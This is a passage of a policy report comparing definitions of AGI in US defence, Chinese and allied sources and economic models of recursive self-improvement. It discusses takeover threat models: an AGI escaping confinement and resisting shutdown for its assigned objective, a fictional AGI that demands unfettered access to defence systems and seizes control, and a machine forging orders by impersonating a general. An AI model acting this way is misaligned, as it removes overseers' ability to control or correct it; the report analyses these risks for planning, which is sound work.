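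The warning about the word is still useful, but the two meanings don't cover every case. An agent that receives a vague assignment and works out its own sub-questions is neither following a set of rules in JASON's sense nor choosing an independent goal. Most of what this report calls question-setting is of this kind.

JASON's advice followed from its definition and from its view of the research. It found "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI, and said that most computer scientists thought the claimed existential threats "at best uninformed". It recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI portfolio modest and significantly support AI that augments people. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, depended at the time on examples that people had labelled. JASON therefore advised the Pentagon to collect and label its own mission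 data, and it expected officials, not machines, to seek out that data.

The panel expected the techniques behind the AI boom to affect AGI "only modestly". That forecast was poor, since the systems that executives now call AGI are large language models, which are deep neural networks. The panel did notice that the boundary between AGI and ordinary AI kept moving. People had long thought that the board game Go required something like general intelligence, until a program won at it and Go became ordinary AI. The panel's first recommendation, that the Pentagon track and invest in whichever areas of AI were advancing fastest, was sound. An office that did so would have come across language models even without a budget line for AGI.

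Later readers could easily miss half of JASON's definition. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists described JASON's AGI as a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals, and said that sentient machines might always remain fiction. An official using that description could conclude that AGI was as far away as ever, even if a system did most office work, because the system seemed to have no goals of its own.

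The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), written for members of Congress, describes "General AI" as human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks, without mentioning goals, seeking data, setting questions or self-improvement. It reports that experts generally agreed such AI was many decades away. Ilachinski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found no consensus between academic and Pentagon definitions even of "AI" itself.

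### Air Force and Army papers, 2018 to 2022

*The US Air Force is working on general artificial intelligence*, a November 2018 article on the technology news site The Next Web, describes a paper by Paul Yaworsky, a scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, that proposed a hierarchical model of intelligence. Yaworsky aimed to describe the order within intelligence at a high level and explain what that order means for the process as a whole. The paper contained no algorithm from which anyone could build a system.

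Yaworsky mainly argued that people did not understand intelligence well enough to model it in hardware or software, and that "perhaps the right questions have not yet been asked", by which he meant questions for human researchers to ask. The passages that The Next Web quotes do not make data-seeking, question-setting or self-improvement a condition of general intelligence. Their only advice is to "proceed with caution", since predictions about AI are almost impossible to get right. The headline alone would give a very different impression of American progress.

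Army officers were writing about AGI at their staff college in the same period. Griesmyer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defined it in one line as a machine capable of performing intelligent human action. His monograph focuses on why people keep expecting AGI too soon, which he attributes to theory advancing faster than hardware. Researchers show on paper what a machine could do and funders pay for it, but the computers of the day prove too weak and the money goes elsewhere. The cycle repeats because hardware improves in irregular bursts.

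Griesmyer's definition includes none of the three criteria. His history does mention self-improvement, in a 1958 conference paper on "Pandemonium", a scheme for programs that could adapt and improve themselves. The idea was already familiar when computers had trouble recognising printed letters, so a claim that a program "self-improves" has never been strong evidence that AGI is near.

Griesmyer concluded that disillusionment was itself a military danger. If commanders expected too much and then cut funding in disappointment, Russia and China could take the lead. This is a sensible warning about budgets but weaker as a forecast. A history of peaks and troughs doesn't show how high the present peak is, and the funding collapse he feared has not happened in the eight years since.

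Hopkins (2022), in *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis at the same college, is much more alarmed and separates AGI from superintelligence more carefully than most later authors. He requires AGI to have hardware, common sense, an understanding of natural language, and the ability to apply knowledge across domains and solve novel complex problems. He lists self-improvement and the design of subordinate AI only as capabilities of superintelligence, along with "network dominance" and "global situational understanding", so an AGI could meet his requirements without ever improving.

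Hopkins takes the step from one to the other largely from the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create a superhuman intelligence. In Hopkins's account, Vinge thought such a machine would repeatedly improve itself and leave humanity far behind. Hopkins studies what an *adversary* could do with a superintelligence, so he assumes that some agent controls it and leaves out question-setting in the strongest sense. The machine's first tasks include protecting its controller and preventing or destroying rival superintelligences.

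Hopkins finds that superintelligence poses an extreme risk to future operations in the medium term, and possibly the near term, and he wants the Pentagon to include it in strategic planning. He uses invented futures set around 2040 and a fictional campaign called Operation Daedalus. Such fiction can help a staff find weak points, for example by prompting them to consider which orders a machine could forge if it could impersonate a general in real time. It can't show how likely such a machine is or when it will arrive, so the suggestion of a near-term risk needs other evidence.

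### A Marine Corps article with some form of all three

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), a February article for Marine Corps University Press, comes nearest of the advisory and military texts discussed here to combining data-seeking, question-setting and self-improvement. It treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds people in all relevant domains, so it has no equivalent of Hopkins's middle stage. Morris and colleagues would call a machine that only matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks Competent AGI, but Zweibelson's definition would not count it as AGI.

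Zweibelson introduces self-improvement through a thought experiment in which a language model writes a doctoral dissertation in a month, and nobody can tell it from a human student's. A thousand copies of the model could write a thousand dissertations in the same month. Zweibelson then imagines a million dissertations, with the new knowledge used to improve the AI, and shortens the time from a week to a day to an hour.

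Zweibelson mostly assumes this process rather than arguing for it. Copying the author speeds up the writing, but a dissertation on crop disease would still have to wait for the crop to grow. Most of a million dissertations "on all different disciplines" would also be of no use in designing an AI. The improvement would compound only if enough of the new knowledge were about AI and each gain made the next one easier, and Zweibelson does not estimate either.

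Zweibelson gives the question-setting criterion its strongest form when he compares AGI with nuclear weapons. A bomb cannot decide to be something else, whereas AGI, he writes, will be the first superweapon "able to change what it exists for". He infers this from the machine's superior intelligence, which would let it bypass or rewrite its original design.

A machine that can change its goals may still have no reason to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, on whose work Zweibelson draws heavily, argued in *Superintelligence* that most agents would try to protect their final goals, because a future self with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones. A machine built to defend a country would judge any new goal by how well it served that defence, and would usually reject it. Zweibelson's fear that AGI might turn on its operators does not depend on a change of goals. A machine could do terrible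 things while pursuing its original goal if people had described that goal badly.

Something like data-seeking occurs only in the fictional scenario that opens the article. In 2030 an American AGI begs the country's leaders for unfettered access to all defence systems, insisting that nothing else can stop its Chinese counterpart. It takes control on 27 May. Within twelve hours the Chinese system responds, and the two destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology. The story is a poor example of a machine that works out which facts it lacks and goes to find them, because the American AGI starts by asking for access and seeks command of the systems more than information from them.

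Even Zweibelson defines AGI by how far it surpasses people. He expects such a machine to seek data, set questions and improve itself, but he does not include these behaviours in his definition, so an official who used them as a checklist for AGI would be relying on his forecast.

Zweibelson argues that the first country to reach AGI may gain an immediate advantage that no collection of weapons could deter, and that its rivals would have no other way to regain parity. A nuclear-armed state might therefore consider striking in the short period before the leader could use its AGI. He also predicts "phantasmal war", in which machines attack a society's shared sense of what is real and people may not notice that they have lost.

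The case for a first strike depends on the advantage being both immediate and overwhelming, which in turn depends on the definition. An intellect that greatly exceeds people in every useful domain might conceivably provide such an advantage. A system that matches people on most cognitive tasks, as in Rounds's Senate bill, would not provide it on the day it was switched on. If a government accepted Zweibelson's reasoning and then heard a rival laboratory announce "AGI" in the weaker sense, it could consider nuclear war over a system with roughly human abilities.

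He also claims that AGI could turn on its masters, and a state that cannot control its AGI gains little from being first. Its rivals might still want to stop it, but they would then be trying to prevent a disaster for everyone, including the leading state. Both sides would share that interest and could negotiate over it, which is hard to do when one expects to rule the other.

### The five problems of Mitre and Predd

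Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, began with the problems AGI would cause for a government and focused less on how the machine would work. They set out five such problems in a February 2025 paper. Mitre (2025) presented them the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Rounds, who introduced his own AGI bill four months later. The testimony describes AGI as having human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". This description covers both Hopkins's AGI and Zweibelson's.

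In the table, agency means acting on the world without step-by-step direction. The judgements in the last two columns follow from Mitre's descriptions, but he does not sort the problems this way himself.

| Problem | Mitre's description | Does it need agency? | Does it need self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A decisive capability appears suddenly, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind | No; officers could choose the targets and give the order | No, though it could shorten the warning |
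| Systemic shifts in power | Armed forces adopt AGI at scale and upset contests such as hiding against finding, or precision against mass | No | No |
| Empowered non-experts | A "malicious mentor" explains to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons | No for advice; some if it also carries out tasks | No |
| Artificial entities | An AGI breaks out of its confines and acts beyond human control | Yes | No |
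| Instability | Rivals race, misread each other and perhaps strike first | No; a belief about the rival's machine can be enough | No; the same applies |

None of the five problems requires self-improvement, and several don't strictly require generality. A model that was excellent at breaking into computers but could do nothing else could still be a wonder weapon, and a narrow system with extensive knowledge of viruses could be a malicious mentor. Only the systemic shifts seem to require generality, because they come from AI doing many kinds of military work at once.

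The fourth problem is the most likely to involve a machine with purposes of its own, but it does not require one. Mitre mentions an AGI whose objectives, which people could have supplied, give it a reason to resist being turned off. For example, a system ordered to keep a radar network running may have a reason to avoid shutdown simply because the radar would stop too. The system would need to gain access that nobody had granted, which makes this problem similar to the strongest form of data-seeking, but it would not need to choose a new final goal.

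Instability is the only one of the five that can arise without a dangerous machine, because a belief about a rival's progress can be enough to cause it. Mitre warned that governments will act on what they think a rival can do and intends, and that these perceptions could matter as much as the technology. Definitions therefore affect this risk, because leaders who think of AGI as Zweibelson does have more reason to panic at a rival's progress than leaders who expect a tireless clerk.

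The first two problems also imply different spending priorities for a defence ministry. If wonder weapons are the main danger, developing them first matters most, and the ministry should put its money into research. On systemic shifts, Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. That would favour spending on training and procurement instead.

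NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a briefing by Mitre, reports that progress on one problem may make another worse, which is a more general version of this difficulty. For example, a government that keeps its best model from amateurs also makes it harder for its own army and its allies to learn to use it.

### Planning without a threshold

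Mitre's definition of AGI, like nearly all the others in this literature, includes no measurement, and it is as vague as the congressional bills about which people and tasks count. That is a serious defect in a planning document, because a planner has to know when to stop preparing and start acting.

Officials have made similar complaints. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Colonel Isaac Faber, who ran the Army's AI integration centre, described AI as a field of researchers trying to create a "general purpose thinking machine" that they had not adequately defined. He said the Pentagon was interested in the useful things they made along the way. John Beieler, the AI chief of the US intelligence community, told the newspaper that it was difficult even to measure whether anyone had produced AGI. This must be harder still when the system is in a rival's laboratory and cannot be tested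 directly.

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, concede that the threshold is "unknown, potentially unknowable", but argue that more advanced AI will transform economies and armed forces whether a company crosses it today, tomorrow or at some date that nobody can identify. In his testimony, Mitre also argued that the national-security community should plan for AGI because it is plausible and its consequences would be profound. He offered the five problems as a rubric for judging the next National Defense Strategy, which can be applied without knowing when AGI will arrive. RAND has also rehearsed the decisions in exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes these as presenting an acute crisis that is also a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI.

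Jackson (2026), also of RAND, uses "advanced AI" for both AGI and superintelligence in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, and argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of national strategy. This broad term suits preparations that would be worth making in any event. Better defences for government networks help against an AI model that is good at hacking, whatever it is called, and a headquarters that can work without its computers is better prepared for many kinds of war.

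The case for planning is therefore convincing for cheap, general preparations, but it is less helpful for deciding the size of the budget. The words "plausible" and "profound" would justify some attention to almost any imaginable catastrophe, and JASON and Mitre could accept both words and still disagree about how many billions to spend. Some decisions also cannot wait for views to change gradually. A government needs a trigger for each all-or-nothing decision, such as taking over a laboratory, disconnecting a model or attacking a rival's data centre.

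Mitre came close to providing a threshold. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. An agency could test one copy of such a model against skilled programmers and calculate how many copies the company's computers could run. The result would not show whether the model was AGI, but it would give warning of the wonder weapon, the problem Mitre put first. The steering committee that Congress created in section 1535 could adopt similar thresholds for most of the other problems, based on how much of a headquarters' work AI can do, how far amateurs get with its help in a supervised trial, and whether a model escapes from a sealed test. The exception is instability, which no test of an American model would reveal. To detect it, officials would have to find out what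 a rival's leaders mean by AGI and what they believe about it.

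## Definitions in China and among United States allies

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, puts a word meaning "general" or "in common use" before the ordinary term for AI. It can refer to a machine with abilities as broad as a human's or to any model that does more than one job, so foreign analysts have to decide how to translate it before they can tell what China's leaders mean by AGI.

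### One phrase, several translations

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the phrase as a Chinese counterpart to "AGI", the term his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English. After studying thousands of Chinese documents, they considered it settled that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

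CSET's own publications are less consistent. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) agrees with GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the Chinese phrase can be translated as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* uses "General Purpose AI", as does CSET's translation of a Chinese text about American technology companies and investor confidence. Translations of a single title also differ. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote what GovAI calls "General Artificial Intelligence" and China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) calls "Artificial General Intelligence (general AI)".

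Context often resolves the ambiguity. One item in the Beijing measures calls for "exploring new paths" to *tongyong* AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. This describes a goal not yet reached, so "AGI" is the better translation there. In June 2025, by contrast, China's industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general" large models with "industry-specific" ones, where *tongyong* only means "not specialised".

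Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, treats both uses as evidence of the same ambition. He starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed the theory of *tongyong* AI as a research topic, and ends with its "AI+" plan of August 2025, with milestones up to 2035. He concludes that AGI has become an explicit policy goal. But the passages he quotes from the AI+ plan are about agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and none mentions AGI.

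However, Sinolytics, a consultancy, reports that China's central government has not formally made AGI a policy goal, although a Politburo meeting in April 2023 stressed developing AGI for the first time. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) describes Chinese policymakers as far more concerned with spreading AI through the economy soon than with developing AGI. Johnson reasonably replies that a state can pursue both aims at once. There is strong evidence that Beijing's city government wants AGI, but the evidence for the central government is weaker, and much of it depends on the translation.

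The choice of translation can greatly change a count of Chinese AGI projects. Johnson mentions a 2023 "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" in Wuhu, which attracted more than 300 teams. An analyst who translates the title with "AGI" would seem to have found more than 300 AGI projects. Translating it with "general-purpose AI" suggests that the teams were looking for uses for existing models, and the word "application" makes this reading more likely. English-speaking readers have had the same dispute about national planning. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* objected that "general-purpose" was the better translation.

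### How the Tong test works

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) undoubtedly uses "general artificial intelligence" to mean AGI. The city government and the science ministry backed its creation in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer-vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. His group set out its definition in *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), first published online in 2023. "Tong" is the first syllable of the Chinese word for "general".

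The test checks whether a system has five features: an unlimited range of tasks, the ability to generate its own tasks, values aligned with people's, an understanding of cause and effect, and a physical or virtual body that can act on its surroundings (embodiment). It takes place in a simulated world containing objects and people.

A task in this world is a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of states that share certain measured features:

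φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, for i = 1, …, k}

Here *s* is a complete state of the world, each function f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, one function could measure how much water the cup holds. The initial set contains every scene in which the cup is empty, and the target set contains every scene in which it is full, wherever the cup is standing. The definition uses sets because no simulation returns to exactly the same state. A computer can produce new tasks indefinitely by choosing new pairs of sets.

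Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed number of tasks can define generality, because if N tasks are too few, N + 1 must also be too few. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. They also concede that an examiner can test only a finite sample, so someone still has to decide how many tasks are enough.

Self-driven task generation means an agent in an open environment works out what to do next without detailed instructions. For example, a household robot should respond to a crying baby even if nobody trained it to. The agent's values give it a reason to act, and its causal understanding lets it identify which actions could work. In the paper's example, a hungry monkey wants bananas but can't jump two metres, so it climbs the tree.

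To test values, the examiner gives the agent no instructions. For example, the examiner might leave a cup on the edge of a table and watch whether the agent moves it somewhere safer. The agent receives separate levels for vision, language, reasoning, movement, learning and values, with no single pass mark. Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* quotes Goertzel, who thinks such tests are useful for evaluating systems in progress but can't measure general intelligence the way a thermometer measures temperature.

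### Task generation compared with question-setting

Of the definitions discussed so far, BIGAI's most clearly requires a system to decide for itself what to do. *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) lists four characteristics of generally intelligent agents, beginning with unlimited tasks. Two later lists from the institute, one with five characteristics and one with three, both include task generation.

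The Tong test's requirement is still weaker than the one some American writers describe. JASON associated AGI with setting independent goals, and Zweibelson imagined a machine that could change its own purpose. The agent in the Tong test chooses to move the cup, but it acts on a value, safety, that its designers gave it. It has more freedom than a system that proposes a research question and waits for approval, but less than one that picks its own final goals. If the mobilisation-warning system described earlier worked this way, it might start checking a second country's railways without asking anyone first, because it valued early warning.

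BIGAI believes this initiative is what makes a machine useful in a home or after an earthquake. An American defence writer would probably see it as the start of a control problem. Peng and colleagues recognise the danger and want separate systems to constrain the tasks an AGI generates and how it behaves.

The Tong test's requirement for aligned values causes more trouble for threat assessment. A machine that could do everything a person can and chose its own tasks, but placed no value on human life, would fail this requirement. An official who applied the definition strictly would not report it as AGI, however dangerous it was. Officials should therefore assess capability and values separately.

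Peng and colleagues specify the values of human society, not those of particular individuals or organisations. Hannas and colleagues expect that in practice the state would supply socialist Party values, and they think this is part of the approach's appeal to a government worried about uncontrollable chatbots.

BIGAI's account has much weaker versions of the other two criteria, seeking data and self-improvement. An agent that explores its surroundings seeks data in a mild sense, since it decides where to look, but the definition does not require it to gain access it has not been granted. The agent must also learn from experience, but it does not have to design a better successor.

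### Chatbots against six-year-olds

Researchers at BIGAI and Peking University have since tried to turn the theory into an experiment. Peng, He and colleagues (2026) first asked parents to rate how well their children could do 124 things, such as warning an adult about a puddle. Their paper, *人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试* (roughly, "Tests for the developmental stages of AGI, inspired by human intelligence"), uses 333 valid answers, for children aged three to six.

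They then connected four models from 2024 and 2025 to a simulated home: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Chinese models from Alibaba and ByteDance. Each model attempted each of eight tasks ten times, for up to ten points an attempt. Six-year-olds averaged above 50 out of 100 on every task. Some models matched them at packing a suitcase. The models scored around 30 on four tasks, including choosing a present and tidying a desk, and lower at building with blocks, doing jigsaws and cleaning a room.

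The comparison is rough, and all four models are now old. The children's scores came mainly from their parents' opinions, while researchers marked the models by hand. The team also removed tasks that suit machines, such as counting to ten. This makes sense when looking for weaknesses, but it lowers the "age" a model appears to have reached.

More importantly, the models received a written description of each task, so the experiment measured how well they carried out chores that someone else had chosen. A model that scored 100 on everything might still have ignored the cup on the edge of the table, because the experiment did not test BIGAI's most distinctive requirement, that a system choose tasks for itself.

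### Chinese doubts about larger language models

Zhu argues that making existing models bigger can't produce AGI. He has compared the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Hannas and colleagues found versions of this view among the heads of several leading institutes. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, described three possible routes: models based on big data, robots that learn by trial and reward, and brain emulation. Even Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thought that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world", although he expected scaling to continue for a long time.

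Hannas and colleagues note that these doubts resemble those of Western critics. Their search of the technical literature found 78 papers, of which they discarded 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 that address problems with language models. These 24 papers show that serious critics work at China's main institutions, but they can't show how common the criticism is, because the team picked them for addressing those problems. Some people at Chinese companies do believe in AGI. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

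In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models lacked a core "reasoning engine" and that no theory supported the hope that reasoning would emerge. GPT-6 Astra's later results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 count against that view. But solving puzzles on a screen is little evidence that a model could clean a room, so the argument about embodiment survives. That argument still has supporters in China, where Caixin's May 2026 commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* claims that the country is preparing for a "post-language-model era".

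### How two analysts would rate one programme

A hypothetical Chinese institute trains its largest model with 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the House superintelligence bill's threshold for a pause. It installs the model in robots, which learn to notice hazards and start useful chores without being told to.

Two analysts with the same facts can assess the institute differently because they use different criteria for AGI. An analyst who counts large training runs would find none and disregard the institute. One who follows Peng and colleagues would see an embodied system that generates its own tasks and place the institute among the leaders. Their assessments would be reversed for a company that had trained three very large language models, each of which waited for a prompt.

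Hannas and colleagues consider it "dangerously misleading" to assume that both countries are competing on the same terms, with model size as the measure. They are right that counting training runs could miss a breakthrough by another route. But the second analyst's count is no better a measure of danger, because a language model that waits for instructions may be able to break into a power company, while a robot that rescues cups without being told to may not.

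The Pentagon's AI futures committee, which must assess adversaries' pursuit of AGI, would be safer recording compute and research direction separately and testing whatever capabilities it can. This is difficult. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* warns that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's AI progress. It adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek became prominent with less computing power than people expected.

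### Definitions used by allies

American allies have mostly regulated AI without defining AGI. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) quotes a government definition of AI as technologies that solve problems autonomously and perform tasks "to achieve defined objectives", sometimes without explicit human guidance. The definition covers sensing, learning and independent action, but sets no required level of ability and has no separate category for AGI.

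Devitt and Copeland link it to the 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which refers to "human-defined objectives". American law still uses that phrase. The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows the newer wording, which covers "explicit or implicit objectives". A machine that set its own tasks would therefore clearly fit the European definition of AI, but whether it fit the American one would be open to dispute.

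The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which must display significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but need not match human ability. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and its preamble lists models copying themselves or training other models as a possible risk. The act contains the most developed definition of general AI among United States allies, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

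In its 2021 national AI strategy, the British government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but it gave no test for recognising such a system. At the Bletchley Park summit two years later, it preferred the term "frontier AI", which the summit's declaration explained mainly as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. China signed the declaration, along with the United States, Australia and the EU. A Chinese translator could naturally render "general-purpose AI" as *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which also means AGI, so a Chinese reader might think the summit was about AGI.

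NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI do not define AGI either. They require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This rule would be sensible for a faulty drone as well as for AGI.

The cyber agencies' joint guidance on AI agents from May 2026 is the allied security text closest to the three criteria. The agents it describes set some of their own questions, since they work towards underspecified objectives. Its advice to limit agents' access applies whether or not they are AGI.

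### "High" and "low" AGI

To clarify this vocabulary, Max (2025) proposes in *High vs. Low AGI* to classify systems by who builds them and why. "Low" AGI is a commercial product accountable to customers and regulators, while "high" AGI is a state's instrument for defence, intelligence or survival, accountable to a chain of command. The labels come from international relations, where "high politics" means war and security and "low politics" means trade and technical cooperation.

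Max also borrows a psychological theory that people think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is distant. Engineers from rival countries negotiating a technical standard deal with specific problems, while leaders thinking about a rival's secret programme rely on stereotypes. Max therefore expects cooperation on low AGI to continue alongside an arms race in high AGI. His main evidence is a 2020 study that found the EU and Russia kept trading energy after their political relations broke down. However, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the example now suggests that such arrangements can collapse quickly.

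The labels help identify who controls a system and whom to negotiate with, but they do little to define AGI. Max describes AGI as performing "across heterogeneous domains at or beyond human proficiency", without specifying how many domains or which humans. Neither label requires a system to seek data, generate tasks or improve itself. His description of high AGI favours closed systems built to be effective at specific tasks, so a narrow missile-defence program might fit it better than a model that could do most office work.

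The same system can also fall into different categories. If a company sells one model to students and to an intelligence agency, the students' copy is low and the agency's copy is high. Max accepts that governments and companies create and dispute the boundary, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties commercial firms to the armed forces, lets programmes fall on both sides of it.

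An analyst could defend labeling the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) as either high or low AGI. Its state backing suggests high AGI, while its published methods and its goal of building robots that comfort babies suggest low AGI. Either way, the analyst would still not know whether the robots work.

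## Theoretical models of recursive self-improvement

Some of the most alarming forecasts in the military literature, such as Zweibelson's, assume that each round of AI research would speed up the next. Economists can help assess this assumption because they have long studied how research builds on earlier research.

### Good's argument in steps

I. J. Good made the original case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With its unstated step filled in (number 4), the argument runs:

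1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. One of these would be better than the machine that designed it, and could design a better one again, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

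Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 needs some further support, because a machine could be a far better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. But at least one round of self-improvement is plausible. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer ought to find something they missed.

The main gap in Good's argument is between steps 4 and 5. Improvements can go on forever and still have a small total. If the first successor is 10 points better on some scale and each later gain is half the size of the one before, no machine in the series ever gets 20 points ahead of the original. Or the gains might stay the same size but take longer each time. Good's argument does not compare how fast the design work gets harder with how fast the designers get better, though he thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics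 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, that diminishing returns or a shortage of some essential input could stop the process.

Good treats self-improvement as a consequence of general ability, not as part of the definition. The loop uses only one of the machine's skills, AI research, so a system that surpassed everyone at it but was hopeless at diplomacy would serve just as well from step 2 onwards. The machine does not have to set its own questions either, since a person could ask it for a better machine. Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

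### The growth model

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. One way to write it is:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, or roughly how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing, and *g* is the proportional rate at which *A* grows. *L* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but in practice λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

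If β is positive and the human staff is fixed, progress slows as *A* rises, so an industry has to keep hiring to maintain steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers the chips can run, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

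The table applies this to a case where λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of *A* | Months if β = 0.5 | Months if β = 1 | Months if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 34 | 60 | 135 |

With β = 0.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 41 months. The formula must stop applying at some point, because a given set of chips can only do so much, however good the software is. With β = 1.5, machines still do all the research and the software still gets better, but each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last, so this is AI R&D automation without recursive self-improvement.

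For a while, the starting speed of progress can matter more than its acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so progress might jump as soon as the copies could do research. In one case they worked through, the software's first doubling takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Although progress slows throughout, the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, while in the table's accelerating case it only doubles in that time.

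### Work that still needs people

The simple model assumes that AI can do every research task and that quantity can substitute for quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates the problem with the second assumption using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The simple model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

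Eth and Davidson point out that if AI could do all but 5% of the work of AI research, human researchers could concentrate on that 5%, which would get 20 times as much attention as before. If no amount of the other work can make up for the human part, this 20-fold increase also limits the overall gain, even if millions more automated researchers are added.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Growth keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

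λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The exponent η (eta) measures how fast efficiency rises as *A* rises, and μ (mu) measures how fast the share of work that needs people shrinks. The remaining parameter, σ (sigma), which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another, with 0 meaning that it does not help at all.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, research is held up by the tasks that still need humans. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, AI can attempt nearly every task, but the same chips have to cover more and more of them, and the total supply of automated researchers grows too slowly to overcome the rising difficulty of research. The model requires the human share of research to keep shrinking fast enough, but not to reach zero. That condition is easier to check in advance than a claim about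 what happens once research is fully automated.

### Experiments and training time

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. If it is above 1, researchers can compensate for scarce computing by thinking harder, and the condition for an explosion is λ > β, as in the simple model. If it is below 1, experiments limit progress, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

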